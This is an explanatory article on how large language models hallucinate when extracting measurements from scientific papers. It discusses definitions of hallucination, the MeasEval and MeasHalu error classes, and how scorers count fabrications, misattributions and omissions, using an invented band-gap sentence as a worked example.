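# Hallucination in large language models that extract data from scientific papers: definition, measurement and reduction

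## How a language model extracts measurements from a paper

Scientific papers report many of their measurements in running text, while databases store them as records with named fields. Measurement extraction turns the text into records by finding each number in a passage and noting its unit, what it describes and the conditions under which it holds. Researchers increasingly use large language models (LLMs) for this, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model takes in the passage and writes the record, which sometimes contains a value the paper never gave, or a real value attached to the wrong sample. These errors are called hallucinations. They are a problem here because database users usually see the number without the sentence it came from.

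Finding a number in a paper is easier than working out what it measures. Harper, Cox and colleagues (2021), in *SemEval-2021 Task 8*, note that many tools can already pick quantities out of text, but that "17 mg" on its own could be a dose of medicine or an amount of additive in concrete. Another of their examples is 520 ± 8 items/kg. To use that figure, a reader has to know that it is an abundance in the Maowei Sea, and when and at what depth the sample was taken. Authors word this information inconsistently, and it may be in a different sentence from the number.

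The records have many uses. Harper and colleagues list databases of marine litter, of the electrical properties of neurons and of zebrafish genes, all of which people still fill largely by hand. Materials science has automated more of the work. Sundaram, Prusty and Batra (2026), in *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning*, describe one project that extracted more than a million records on 24 polymer properties from 2.4 million articles. Another project assembled 67,573 entries on magnetic materials and trained models on them to predict the temperatures at which a material's magnetic order changes. Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *MeasHalu*, a study of hallucination in this task, add meta-analysis, the pooling of results from many papers. In all of these uses, a wrong record ends up in an average or a training set.

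### The MeasEval scheme

Much of the research on this task uses the definitions from MeasEval, a 2021 shared task in which research groups ran their systems on the same data. Harper and colleagues, who organised it, took paragraphs from 110 openly licensed articles spread evenly over ten subject areas. At least two people annotated each paragraph, and their differences were then settled in a meeting. The corpus contains 1,663 quantities, 1,164 for training and 499 for testing. Researchers treat the agreed annotations, called the gold annotation, as the correct answer, although annotators often disagree about everything beyond the number and its unit.

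A quantity in this scheme is a number together with its unit, copied from the text without conversion or rounding at this stage. Values in a row, as in "200, 300 or 400 ml", form a single quantity. The unit also gets a separate field, which stays empty for a count such as "12 samples". A modifier is a label for how to read the number. Göpfert, Kuckertz and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement Extraction with Natural Language Processing*, list the labels that MeasEval uses: approximate, count, range, list, mean, median, tolerance and a few combinations of these. Without a modifier, an approximate figure looks exact. Chen, Xu and Cheng (2026), in *From unstructured to structured*, report that LLMs tend to present approximate figures as exact, returning "400 °C" where the paper has "approximately 400 °C".

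The measured entity is the object, event or phenomenon that the quantity describes, and the measured property is the attribute that was measured. *Multi-Source (Pre-)Training for Cross-Domain Measurement, Unit and Context Extraction* (Li, Martschat and Ponzetto, 2023) gives the example "The book was 600 pages long and weighed 0.5 kg", in which the book is the entity for both quantities. A property need not be a noun, so the verb "weighed" can be a property. A qualifier is a condition that a reader needs to interpret the quantity, such as the pressure at which a liquid boiled.

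Three relations link these parts. HasProperty links an entity to its property. HasQuantity links the property to the quantity, or the entity to the quantity if the text names no property. Qualifies links a qualifier to the part it limits. All three are optional because a paragraph may not contain every part.

The following sentence is invented, and serves as the running example from here on:

> Films annealed at 450 °C for 2 h had a band gap of 3.2 eV, against 3.4 eV for untreated films.

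Annealing is heating a material to change its structure, and the band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current. The sentence holds four quantities. One reasonable annotation is this:

| Quantity | Unit | Measured entity | Measured property | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 eV | eV | Films | band gap | annealed at 450 °C for 2 h |
| 3.4 eV | eV | untreated films | band gap | none |
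| 450 °C | °C | Films | annealed | none |
| 2 h | h | Films | annealed | none |

No modifier applies, because each quantity is a single plain value. For 3.2 eV, the relations run from "Films" to "band gap" (HasProperty), from "band gap" to "3.2 eV" (HasQuantity), and from the annealing phrase to "3.2 eV" (Qualifies). Even a sentence this short is difficult to extract from, because "band gap" occurs once but applies to two values, and "450 °C" is both a quantity and part of the condition on another quantity. The two band gaps can be told apart only by which films they belong to, so a record that drops the entity and the qualifier leaves two contradictory numbers for what looks like one material.

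The two annealing rows are debatable. They follow the gold annotation that Huang and colleagues print for a very similar sentence, about samples annealed at up to 798 °C. That annotation makes the samples the entity and the annealing phrase the property. But Li and colleagues cite another MeasEval sentence, about a "wet alkaline digestion" at 100 °C, in which the annotators made the process the entity and marked no property. An extractor that treated the annealing of the films the same way would not have misread the text.

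### Taggers and generative models

A program can fill in such a table in two different ways. One is to use a tagger, which labels words already in the text. Taggers usually mark each word as the beginning of a span (a continuous stretch of text with one role), the inside of a span, or outside any span. "3.2" would begin a quantity, "eV" would continue it, and "had" would be outside any span. Li and colleagues built a typical system with two stages. One model first finds all the quantities. The program then puts markers around one quantity at a time, and a second model labels the unit, entity and property that go with it. The second stage would run four times for the films sentence, once per quantity. Seven of the eight main systems that Harper and colleagues describe from the 2021 competition were taggers.

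A tagger returns positions in the source text, so every value it outputs also appears in the paper. It can still make errors, such as labeling "band gap" as the entity or attaching 3.4 eV to the annealed films. But it cannot return 3.3 eV, because that string does not appear in the paper.

A generative model can output a number that appears nowhere in the source passage. *From Text to Insight* (Schilling-Wilhelmi, Ríos-García and colleagues, 2024) explains how such a model produces text. The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the input, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The program picks one, adds it to the input, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A wrong token stays in the input, so the rest of the answer builds on the mistake. The source passage affects the probabilities, often very strongly, but the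 model can still write any number because its vocabulary contains the tokens needed to spell it out.

In practice the user supplies the passage with an instruction. Sundaram and colleagues give an example that asks for the fracture toughness of alumina and the testing conditions, names the fields to fill in, and tells the model to write "null" where the text reports no value. The answer usually comes as JSON, a plain-text format of named fields that other software can read. For the annealed films it might be:

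```
{"material": "films", "property": "band gap",
 "value": 3.2, "unit": "eV",
 "condition": "annealed at 450 °C for 2 h"}
```

Software can force the output into this format by blocking every token that would break it, a technique that Chen and colleagues recommend. This prevents only syntax errors, because a record with 3.3 in the value field is valid JSON even if that number is wrong.

Kohler and Daniel (2021), in *What's in a Measurement?*, found this problem in an early test of a large generative model on MeasEval. They gave GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, seven annotated paragraphs as examples and then the test paragraphs one at a time. In many cases it returned text that was not in the paragraph. For one paragraph it gave the quantity "1016 cm-3", the unit "cm-3" and the entity "injection level range", none of which occurred there. Other answers joined words from separate places into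 one phrase. These errors occurred even though Kohler and Daniel had set the model's temperature, which controls how often it picks a less likely token, to zero. That setting makes the output more repeatable, but the most likely continuation of a prompt can still be a number that is not in the source.

Researchers moved away from taggers despite this record, largely because training data takes so much work to produce. A tagger learns from passages that experts have labelled by hand, and its categories are fixed once training ends. According to Sundaram and colleagues, adding a new type of entity or relation generally means annotating and training again, whereas with an LLM the user rewrites the prompt. Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues write that workflows that once took weeks or longer to develop can now be prototyped in a two-day hackathon.

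The older systems also struggle with records that have many linked parts. Sundaram and colleagues cite a pipeline for polymer solar cells that tagged terms and then linked them by rules, such as how close together they were in the text. Its F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, defined below) was 0.69 for records with two parts and 0.43 for records with four. Many of these taggers also process only about 512 tokens at a time, so they cannot connect a composition in the methods section with a value several pages later. An LLM can process the whole paper and write the nested record in one go, but it may still link the parts incorrectly.

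Wording also varies between papers. The same compound may appear as "lithium cobalt oxide", "LCO" or "LiCoO2". Extractors with hand-written rules, which came before the taggers, handled this variety badly. The precision of ChemDataExtractor, the best known of them in chemistry, fell from 90% to 66% when researchers applied rules tuned on papers about organic materials to inorganic chemistry and physics. LLMs handle unfamiliar phrasing far better. Their ability to rephrase helps here, but it also lets them write down something the paper does not contain.

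### Faithful to the paper, or true of the world

Huang and colleagues describe hallucination in general as the generation of "ungrounded or factually incorrect content". Output is ungrounded, or unfaithful, if the source supplied to the model does not support it, and factually incorrect if it is false about the world. Output often has both failings, but it can have only one.

Suppose the films paper reports a band gap of 3.2 eV for its annealed films because of a typing error, and the true value was 3.1 eV. A model that returns 3.2 eV is faithful to the paper but wrong about the films. If it returns 3.1 eV, it has hallucinated even though the value is right, because nothing in the text supports it. An unsupported answer is more likely in the material field. The sentence never names the material, but 3.2 eV is about the textbook band gap of anatase, a form of titanium dioxide, so a model could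 well write "TiO2", and that might be correct. Huang and colleagues give inferred chemical formulas like this as an example of how extraction systems compromise faithfulness.

For extraction, faithfulness to the paper is a better test than truth. A record should show what one particular paper reported. If a model fills gaps with values typical of its training data, a meta-analysis will count the same common assumption repeatedly as if it were many independent measurements, and unusual results will be lost. A person can also check faithfulness by reading the paper, whereas checking the truth of a band gap requires measuring it again.

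The standard counts as errors some correct and useful inferences that some researchers want. For example, Sundaram and colleagues describe a workflow for shock physics papers that deliberately calculated missing values from physical relations, such as stiffness from density and wave speed. That seems reasonable as long as the database marks such values as derived, because otherwise readers can't tell derived or guessed values from printed ones in the same column.

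Whatever the standard, researchers need a way to count how often an extractor meets it. Precision is the share of returned items that are correct, and recall is the share of items in the gold annotation that the extractor found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it stays low if either of them is low. GPT-3's overall result on MeasEval was a precision of 0.402 and a recall of 0.157, which gives an F1 of 0.226. Part of the low recall was by design, as Kohler and Daniel had not asked it for modifiers or qualifiers. (MeasEval's official score is a variant of F1 that gives credit for partly correct spans.)

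Sundaram and colleagues consider low precision arguably worse than low recall in a database, since a missing record only makes the collection smaller, while a wrong one goes unnoticed until someone checks it independently. Hallucinated records lower precision, but so do misreadings. An invented value of 3.3 eV lowers it as much as a real value of 3.4 eV attached to the wrong films.

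## What counts as a hallucinated value, unit or relation

Researchers do not agree on which extraction errors to call hallucinations. Some use the word only for a value that the paper does not contain, while others use it for almost any difference from the gold annotation. The same output could therefore have a low hallucination rate in one study and a high rate in another. Huang and colleagues use the word broadly in MeasHalu, where they sort measurement hallucinations into five classes, partly to decide which errors to penalise when training a model.

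### The five classes in MeasHalu

Fabrication and out-of-scope extraction concern the quantity itself. Inference bias and role definition concern the relations between the parts, and misclassification can affect either.

A **fabrication** is a value that appears nowhere in the source, or a returned string that contains no valid number. For the films sentence, 3.3 eV would be a fabrication, and so would "high temperature" in the quantity field. The term fits the second example poorly, because the model may have copied those words correctly from the paper and only put them in the wrong field.

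**Out-of-scope extraction** means returning a number that is in the text but is not a measurement there. Huang and colleagues give the examples "Fig. 4" and "4S RNA". The figure number is only a label. The RNA is a harder case because "4S" began as a measurement of how fast the molecule settles in a centrifuge but is now part of its name. A model that returned it as a quantity would record a measurement that the paper does not report.

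**Misclassification** occurs when the extracted span includes neighbouring words. A model might return "band gap of 3.2 eV" as the quantity, which includes the property, or "Films annealed at 450 °C for 2 h" as the entity where the annotation has only "Films". The number is right in both cases, and the longer entity arguably identifies the sample better than the annotation.

**Inference bias** is an error that follows from an earlier one. A model writes its answer in order, so after choosing the wrong entity it may choose a property and qualifiers to match. Huang and colleagues print an output for a sentence about samples annealed in a furnace at up to 798 °C. Partway through training, their model gave the entity as "furnace" instead of "Samples", with a probability of 0.547 for the token that begins "furnace" and 0.376 for "Samples". The furnace was that hot, but the record would describe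 laboratory equipment. The mistake did not affect the property, which the model gave as "temperatures" both here and after further training, when it had the entity right.

**Role definition** errors mix up the entity and the property, for example by making "band gap" the entity and "films" the property. The record still contains all the information, and a person could probably work out what it meant, but software that looks up every value of the property "band gap" would miss it.

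None of the five classes covers omission, where a value in the gold annotation is missing from the output. They cover misattribution, where a value from the source is linked to the wrong entity, property or condition, only if an earlier error led to it. These gaps are surprising, because Huang and colleagues list wrong entities and overlooked qualifiers among the typical hallucinations at the start of their paper, and they reward complete sets of relations in training.

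### A faulty output for the films sentence

The running example was "Films annealed at 450 °C for 2 h had a band gap of 3.2 eV, against 3.4 eV for untreated films." Suppose a model returned these records:

| Quantity | Unit | Measured entity | Measured property | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 °C | °C | Films | annealed | none |
| 3.4 eV | eV | Films | band gap | annealed at 450 °C for 2 h |
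| 3.2 eV | eV | untreated films | band gap | none |
| 300 K | K | Films | none | none |

The 450 °C record is correct. The 300 K value is fabricated, because the sentence gives no such temperature. It looks plausible and may even be true of these films, since laboratories measure many band gaps at room temperature, which is about 300 K.

The two band gaps are misattributions. The values, units, entities, property and qualifier are all in the text, so a program that searched the sentence for each returned value would flag only the 300 K. But in the sentence the annealed films have the smaller band gap, by 0.2 eV, and in the records they have the larger one. Anyone using the database to study annealing would find an effect of the right size but in the wrong direction.

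The MeasHalu classes do not fit the swap well. Role definition does not apply, because the films are still the entity and the band gap is still the property. Inference bias might explain the wrong qualifier, if the model first attached 3.4 eV to the annealed films and then added the annealing phrase to match. But no class covers the original error of linking that value to the annealed films.

The missing record for "2 h" is an omission. The duration still appears in the qualifier on 3.4 eV, where a person could find it but a search for annealing times would not.

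The score for this output depends heavily on what one counts. The model returned four quantities, and three of them match the four in the gold annotation, so precision and recall are both 0.75 for quantities alone. For whole records, both fall to 0.25. Counting only fabrications gives one hallucination in four records, while counting misattributions as well gives three.

Misattributions can be hard to notice afterwards. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) describes a test in which researchers planted errors in data that people had extracted from ten sources, then asked a language model to check the table. Swapped rows and swapped columns put the wrong data in 40 cells. The model caught none of these errors and cited page numbers in support of the misplaced entries. It also identified only one of four passages of random text unrelated to the sources. The test was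 small and did not focus on measurements, but it gives little reason to expect that a model checking extracted data will find a swapped band gap.

### The narrow and broad definitions

Narrowly defined, a hallucination is something that the source does not support. Researchers usually check item by item whether a given value or material is in the paper. The broad definition counts any structural mismatch with the gold annotation as a hallucination. Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues come close to the broad definition when they give "hallucination" as another name for a false positive, a returned entry that does not match the gold annotation.

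The narrow definition leaves out most of the errors in at least one large comparison. Ning, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature*, ran 12 versions of five extraction tools on 200 papers to collect band gaps, and sorted the wrong records by type:

| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| Value is in the paper but is not a band gap | 461 |
| Material is in the paper, but the paper gives no band gap for it | 394 |
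| Description of the material lacks necessary detail | 294 |
| Hallucination: material or value is absent from the paper | 265 |
| Value is of the wrong kind, such as an approximate value without its "~" | 114 |
| Wrong unit | 40 |
| Two or more materials have their values interchanged | 14 |

Hallucination in the narrow sense makes up about a sixth of these labels. The shares are only a rough guide, because a record could get two labels, two of the five tools were not generative, and the language models were weak by current standards. The straight swap in the films example was the rarest error, and the tools far more often mistook some other value for a band gap.

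More recent work also suggests that misattribution is a large part of the problem. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to collect electro-optic coefficients, which describe how strongly an electric field changes the way a crystal bends light. In a diagnostic run, nearly half of the false positives were correct numbers attached to the wrong details. For example, the model might record a coefficient under the wrong crystal direction, or as measured on a clamped crystal when the crystal was free to move. Manoj and colleagues count any difference between the record and "what the source actually established" as an error.

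The main argument for the narrow definition is that invention and misreading are different problems. A tagger can misread a sentence but cannot invent a value. Invented values are also much easier to find than misread ones, because a program can check whether each value appears in the paper. This check does not depend on where an annotator ended a span.

Readers may mistake a low hallucination rate for a low error rate. *From Papers to Property Tables* (2026), which tested a language model on 30 papers, many of them on shock experiments, reports a "marked absence of hallucinations", meaning that the model did not make up experiments or return physically implausible values. It also reports that the model sometimes misread numbers from figures. A misread number may well not appear in the paper, so it could count as a hallucination even on the narrow definition. Under the study's wording, a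 made-up but plausible value would not count as a hallucination.

The argument for the broad definition is that a wrong number harms a database user equally whether the model invented it or copied it from the next clause. Manoj and colleagues built a test dataset with known errors and found that, before cleaning, 89% of the twenty largest values were wrong. Anyone searching for the best material looks at the largest values first, and a misattributed value can be among them as easily as an invented one.

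But the broad definition also counts as hallucination a span that is a few words too long, or a correct answer in different words. Dagdelen, Dunn and colleagues (2024), in *Structured information extraction from scientific text with large language models*, trained GPT-3 to extract materials and their applications from abstracts. Its F1 score for applications was 0.537 when every word had to match the annotation, and 0.832 when people judged, on a sample of the test data, whether the answer meant the same thing. The two scores are not strictly comparable, but much of the apparent error was evidently a matter of phrasing, which it would be misleading to call hallucination.

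In most cases, a better test is whether the source supports the whole record. The swap fails because the sentence does not support the claim that the annealed films had a band gap of 3.4 eV. A slightly long span passes as long as it still describes the right thing. Some researchers already use the word "hallucination" in roughly this way. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for hallucination in general, includes output that contradicts the input as well as output that the input does not support. *Reliable End-to-End Material Information Extraction from the Literature* (Wang, Raj and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of its systems for alloy papers produced 12 non-existent materials because it mistook discussions of earlier work or hypothetical cases for a paper's own experiments. It describes such materials as hallucinated, even though a model can produce them from words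 in the source.

The drawback is that someone has to read and understand the passage, because a text search is not enough. If a study cannot do this for every record, separate counts of fabrications, misattributions and omissions on a sample would still be more informative than a single hallucination rate.

### Hard cases

Some outputs differ from the text but are not clearly wrong, and others are wrong but not obviously hallucinations. The table shows how six of these cases are usually classified.

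| Output | Narrow definition | Broad definition | What a database user would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted unit | Acceptable if the conversion is right | Mismatch, unless the scorer converts units first | A common unit, with the original kept |
| Formula inferred from a name | Disputed | Mismatch if the annotation has only the name | The formula, marked as inferred |
| Value calculated from reported values | Acceptable if it follows from the text | Depends on the annotation rules | The value, marked as calculated |
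| True value recalled from training | Hallucination | Mismatch | No value |
| Filled field where the paper reports nothing | Hallucination | Mismatch | "Not reported" |
| Omission | Not a hallucination | Mismatch, but many studies count it separately | The missing part, above all if it is a condition |

**Converted units.** A model might return 450 °C as 723 K. MeasEval's annotators copied quantities as printed, so this would not match their annotation. Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues recommend avoiding this problem by converting both the output and the annotation to standard units before comparing them. Conversion can introduce errors, though, and unit errors can be large. Ning and colleagues give the example of confusing 100 meV with 100 eV, a thousandfold difference. Even a correct conversion can imply more precision than the paper claimed, since 450 °C is exactly 723.15 K. If the database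 keeps the original string, anyone can check or redo the conversion. Changes of notation can also cause mismatches. Saier, Ohta and colleagues (2023), in *HyperPIE*, found that when a model writes "λ" in place of the symbol's typesetting code, a check marks the result as absent from the text.

Dagdelen and colleagues found that their models sometimes wrote "SiO2" in the formula field when the passage mentioned only "silica". They call this hallucination even if the formula is right, because the passage does not include it. But they do not want to require every answer to appear word for word in the text. For example, if a passage contains both "p-ZnSe doped with N" and "nitrogen-doped ZnSe", a model can usefully standardise both to "N-doped". They accept this because the passage fully justifies the inference, whereas a hallucination is "simply plausible".

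The distinction is a good one, but silica seems to be wrongly classed as a guess. Silica is silicon dioxide, so a chemist can infer SiO2 from the name about as safely as "N" from "nitrogen". "Iron oxide" would be a better example, because several compounds share that name and a model that wrote Fe2O3 would be choosing between them. Writing "TiO2" for the unnamed films would be a guess too. Dagdelen and colleagues were also more lenient when they scored outputs by hand. They marked an answer wrong if a reader could not plausibly infer it from the abstract, and "SiO2" for silica might well pass that test. For a database, the simplest solution is to store the printed name in one field and the inferred formula in another.

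**Calculated values.** Ning and colleagues quote the phrase "the bandgap decreases from 2.07 eV by 0.15 eV". A database user probably wants the final band gap, 1.92 eV, which the phrase does not contain. A text search would flag this value as a fabrication. Wang and colleagues would accept it, since their gold annotation includes correct values that one can reach "through valid reasoning". That seems right for simple arithmetic, but it is harder to defend when the calculation needs an outside assumption, as with the stiffness values in the shock physics workflow, because the formula may not hold for the material. The paper then supports the inputs but not necessarily the result, so the record should include the inputs and the formula.

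**Recalled values.** The 300 K in the faulty output may be a value the model recalled from its training data. Bang and colleagues judge output against two sources, the training data and the input. A correctly recalled value agrees with the training data, but only the input matters for extraction, so the value counts as hallucinated if the input doesn't contain it. Such values are hard to catch because true values pass a check on whether a number is physically possible. A database user might well want the value, but only in a record that credits the paper that reported it. Otherwise the database may credit the measurement to a group that never made it.

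A template that asks for a film's thickness can lead the model to supply one even if the paper doesn't report it. Wang and colleagues mark most unreported properties as "not reported" and count any value extracted for them as a false positive, but they fill some gaps by rule. If a paper does not list an element in an alloy's composition, they enter zero. If it does not mention a processing step such as ageing (holding an alloy at a moderate temperature to change its properties), they record that the step did not happen. The first rule is reasonable, because authors normally list what is in their alloy. The second is riskier, because authors may leave out a routine step, and a reader of the database can't tell "not aged" from "ageing not mentioned". A model that follows such a rule is scored as correct, although the only support for its answer is an omission in the paper.

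Users need to know the conditions under which a value was measured. Manoj and colleagues conclude that once wrong numbers are under control, missing measurement conditions become the main limit on their database, because many of its records have no listed condition that tells them apart. A guessed condition would make these records look different without giving users a sound reason to treat them differently. It would be better to leave the field empty and have someone check the paper.

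**Omissions.** Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues count omissions as false negatives, separate from hallucinations. This works well for a whole missing record, like the one for "2 h", which leaves the database short of one annealing time, but less well for a missing condition. If the model had returned 3.2 eV for the right films but left out the annealing, every word of the record would be in the paper, yet it would seem to contradict the 3.4 eV for untreated films. Ning and colleagues treat records that describe the material incompletely as wrong rather than missing. They are right, because such a record would mislead a database user in much the same way as a misattributed value.

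## How extractions are scored against gold annotations

The faulty output for the films sentence had three of the four quantities right but only one of the four whole records. Scoring programs differ in how much each of these results counts toward a single score. MeasEval's scorer, which set the ranking in the 2021 competition, gives separate credit for each part of a record.

### The steps of the MeasEval scorer

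The scorer Harper and colleagues describe first pairs each returned quantity with its counterpart in the gold annotation. It then compares anything the model attached to that quantity, such as an entity or property, only with the parts of the paired gold record.

Pairing has to come first because an entity can be in the text and still belong to a different number. Harper and colleagues give the example of a sentence in which a dog weighs 25 pounds and some cats weigh 9 lbs on average. A model that gives "dog" as the entity for 9 lbs should earn nothing, even though "dog" is an entity in the sentence. In the films output, the entities are "Films" three times and "untreated films" once. The gold annotation has the same list, so a scorer that compared only the lists would find no errors. After pairing, only one of the four entities is right, the one for 450 °C.

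The scorer then scores nine components: the spans for the quantity, entity, property and qualifier; the unit and modifier; and the HasQuantity, HasProperty and Qualifies relations. Each item becomes a table row with two scores. Exact match is 1 if the returned item is identical to the gold one and 0 if not. Overlap F1, which decided the competition, gives partial credit to a span that shares some words with the gold span. Units and modifiers have no span of their own, so they get 1 or 0 on both measures. A relation gets 1 if it has the right type and each of its ends at least overlaps the corresponding gold span.

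Next, the scorer adds a row with a score of 0 for every item that is only in the gold annotation or only in the output, and averages the scores over all rows to get the final score. Without the added rows, a model could score well by returning only the few items it was most likely to get right, and inventing extra items would not lower its score.

### Partial credit for a span

Suppose the gold quantity is "3.2 eV" and the model returns "band gap of 3.2 eV", which Huang and colleagues would class as a misclassification. The scorer splits both spans at the spaces. That gives two gold words and five returned words, and the two spans have two words in common:

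- Word precision: 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4
- Word recall: 2 ÷ 2 = 1
- Overlap F1: 2 × 0.4 × 1 ÷ (0.4 + 1) ≈ 0.57

The exact match score is 0. Partial credit seems fair, since the number is right and its meaning is clear from the record.

However, overlap F1 treats all words alike. If a model returned "3.3 eV" and the scorer paired it with "3.2 eV", the shared "eV" would give an overlap F1 of 0.5, almost as high as the score for the right band gap with three extra words. Splitting at spaces also means that "3.2eV" has no word in common with "3.2 eV" and would score 0, even though the two mean the same thing.

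### The faulty output scored

The films output gave 450 °C correctly, swapped the two band gaps, invented 300 K and left out 2 h. The table shows its score on each component. It omits modifiers because neither the output nor the gold annotations contain any. An item that appears in both but is wrong in the output takes up one row and scores 0.

| Component | In gold | Returned | Correct | Rows | Average |
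|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Unit | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Measured entity | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Measured property | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Qualifier | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.00 |
| HasQuantity | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| HasProperty | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Qualifies | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.00 |
| All rows | 26 | 24 | 14 | 32 | 0.44 |

Precision and recall are both 0.75 for quantities but far lower for two of the three relations. HasProperty has a precision of 0.33 and a recall of 0.25, and Qualifies has 0 for both. The swap does not affect the score for the third relation, HasQuantity, because that relation links "band gap" to each value and both values are band gaps.

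Each swapped record still gets half the marks because four of its eight rows are correct. The invented 300 K adds four rows that score zero, while the missing 2 h adds six because its gold record has more parts. The omission therefore lowers this output's score more than the fabrication does. For a database, the fabrication should lower the score more, if Sundaram and colleagues are right that a wrong record does more harm than a missing one.

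These figures assume that two spans overlap only if they cover some of the same stretch of text. "Films" opens the sentence and "untreated films" closes it, so they do not overlap. A scorer that compared only the words and ignored capitals would find "films" in both. It would then score each of the two wrong entities 0.67 and accept both of the wrong HasProperty links, raising HasProperty from 0.25 to 0.75. This is a particular risk with generative models because they usually return strings without positions, so someone has to work out which "films" in the text each string refers to.

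### What the average measures

The quantity score in the table is 0.60 because of the penalty rows, although precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. With three correct items, one invented and one missing, F1 is 2 × 3 ÷ (2 × 3 + 1 + 1) = 0.75, but the average over rows is 3 ÷ (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.60. When every row is either fully correct or an item found only in the extraction or only in the gold annotations, an ordinary F1 of *F* becomes *F* ÷ (2 − *F*). MeasEval's overlap F1 therefore tends to be lower than the F1 that other studies would report for the same output.

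Averaging over rows may explain most of the gap between two scores in MeasHalu. Huang and colleagues report 0.170 on qualifiers for their largest model, but an F1 of 0.315 on sparse components such as qualifiers under a relaxed criterion that accepts partial overlap. They attribute the low score to strict matching, which counts "respect to earth" as completely wrong when the annotation is "with respect to earth". But MeasEval's overlap F1 would already give that answer 0.86. An F1 of 0.315 becomes about 0.19 when averaged over rows. This explanation assumes that the two scores cover the same items and that the 0.170 is an official overlap score, like the competition results listed beside it.

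It is also unclear at first what the overall score averages. Harper and colleagues describe it as an average across all nine components. LIORI, the system that won the competition, scored as follows:

| Component | LIORI's score |
|---|---|
| Quantity | 0.861 |
| Unit | 0.722 |
| Modifier | 0.642 |
| HasQuantity | 0.482 |
| Measured property | 0.467 |
| Measured entity | 0.437 |
| HasProperty | 0.318 |
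| Qualifier | 0.163 |
| Qualifies | 0.092 |

The plain mean of these nine scores is 0.465, but LIORI's overall score was 0.519. The scorer evidently averages over all rows, so components with more items count for more. This raises the overall score above the plain mean because quantities are common and easy to extract, while qualifiers are rare and hard. The films output likewise scored 0.44 over all rows, but the mean of its eight components was 0.38. CONNER, which came second in the competition, scored 0.473 overall despite scoring zero on both qualifiers and the Qualifies relation. For a database that needs measurement conditions, the component scores are much more informative than the overall score.

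### Duplicates and the winning system

MeasEval's scorer lets several returned quantities match the same gold quantity. Harper and colleagues allowed this so that a system could get credit for more than one partial match, but it also rewards a system for returning the same quantity more than once.

Suppose the films output included 3.2 eV a second time, with "Films" as the entity. The extra row would raise the quantity score from 0.60 to 0.67, because the repeated value is correct. The entity score would rise from 0.20 to 0.33, because one of the two entities given for the value would be right. A model that cannot identify which films a value belongs to can therefore score higher by returning both answers than by returning only the wrong one, but the database would hold two contradictory records for one measurement.

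LIORI, a two-stage tagger, benefited more from duplicate and overlapping quantities than any other system that Harper and colleagues checked. Its output contained 125 exact duplicates and 32 quantities that partly overlapped another, on a test set with only 499 gold quantities. Removing the exact duplicates lowered its overall score from 0.519 to 0.499, and removing the overlapping quantities as well lowered it to 0.487. CONNER's score fell only from 0.473 to 0.470. LIORI still came first, but its lead shrank from 0.046 to 0.017.

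Some of that fall came from losing correct answers rather than undeserved credit. Harper and colleagues kept whichever duplicate came first in the file, even if a later one was better. If the gold quantity was "approximately 23 mm" and the output had "23 mm" followed by "approximately 23 mm", they deleted the correct one. The same could happen to a correct entity or property. Before the official scoring, they had already removed duplicates of entire annotation sets from a few submissions, so the published ranking does not reflect the worst cases of duplication.

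A scorer can avoid the problem by letting each gold item match only once. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), which tests how well models extract overlapping and conflicting statements, lists every pair of returned and gold items that are similar enough, then accepts the most similar pairs first. Each item can be in only one accepted pair, so a duplicate counts as an error. When an item consists of two statements, its similarity score is the lower of the two statements' scores. A similar rule would suit measurements, because a perfect match on the value could not make up for naming the wrong film.

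### Counting fields in a whole paper

MeasEval scores single paragraphs. When a model reads a whole paper and fills in a fixed set of fields for each material, exact spans matter less, and researchers usually count fields instead. *MatExtractBench* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark covering solar cells and nanomaterials that act like enzymes, gives detailed rules for counting them. It compares one field of one material in one paper at a time.

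Suppose a database has five fields for the annealed films. The table applies the rules of MatExtractBench to one possible output.

| Field | Gold | Returned | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annealing temperature | 450 °C | 450 °C | True positive |
| Band gap | 3.2 eV | 3.4 eV | False positive and false negative |
| Annealing time | 2 h | empty | False negative |
| Measurement temperature | empty | 300 K | False positive |
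| Thickness | empty | empty | True negative |

Precision and recall are both 1 ÷ 3, because the model returned three values, the gold record has three, and only one matches. The wrong band gap lowers both precision and recall, because the model returned a false value and missed the real one. The correctly empty thickness field affects neither measure, so the only benefit of correctly leaving a field blank is avoiding a false positive.

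Fields get no partial credit, so if a field should list two additives and the model finds only one, the whole field is wrong. When a material has no usable record in the output, each of its gold values is a false negative. A record for a material outside the target set adds a false positive for every field it fills. A duplicate record that the scorer cannot assign does the same, so repeating an answer lowers the score.

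*Material Database Agent* (2026), which extracts manufacturing settings such as power and layer thickness, counts a wrong value only as a false positive and reserves false negatives for empty cells. On the films record, this would leave precision at 0.33 but raise recall to 0.50 and F1 from 0.33 to 0.40. Counting a wrong value as both kinds of error seems better, because a recall of 0.50 suggests that the model found half the gold values when it found one of three.

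False positives in fields that the gold annotation leaves empty, such as the 300 K, are the closest measure of fabrication. In MatExtractBench, an empty gold field means that experts found no value in the paper, or not enough evidence for one, so a model that fills it has probably made the value up. The total number of false positives is a much less accurate measure of fabrication because it also includes misattributions such as the 3.4 eV.

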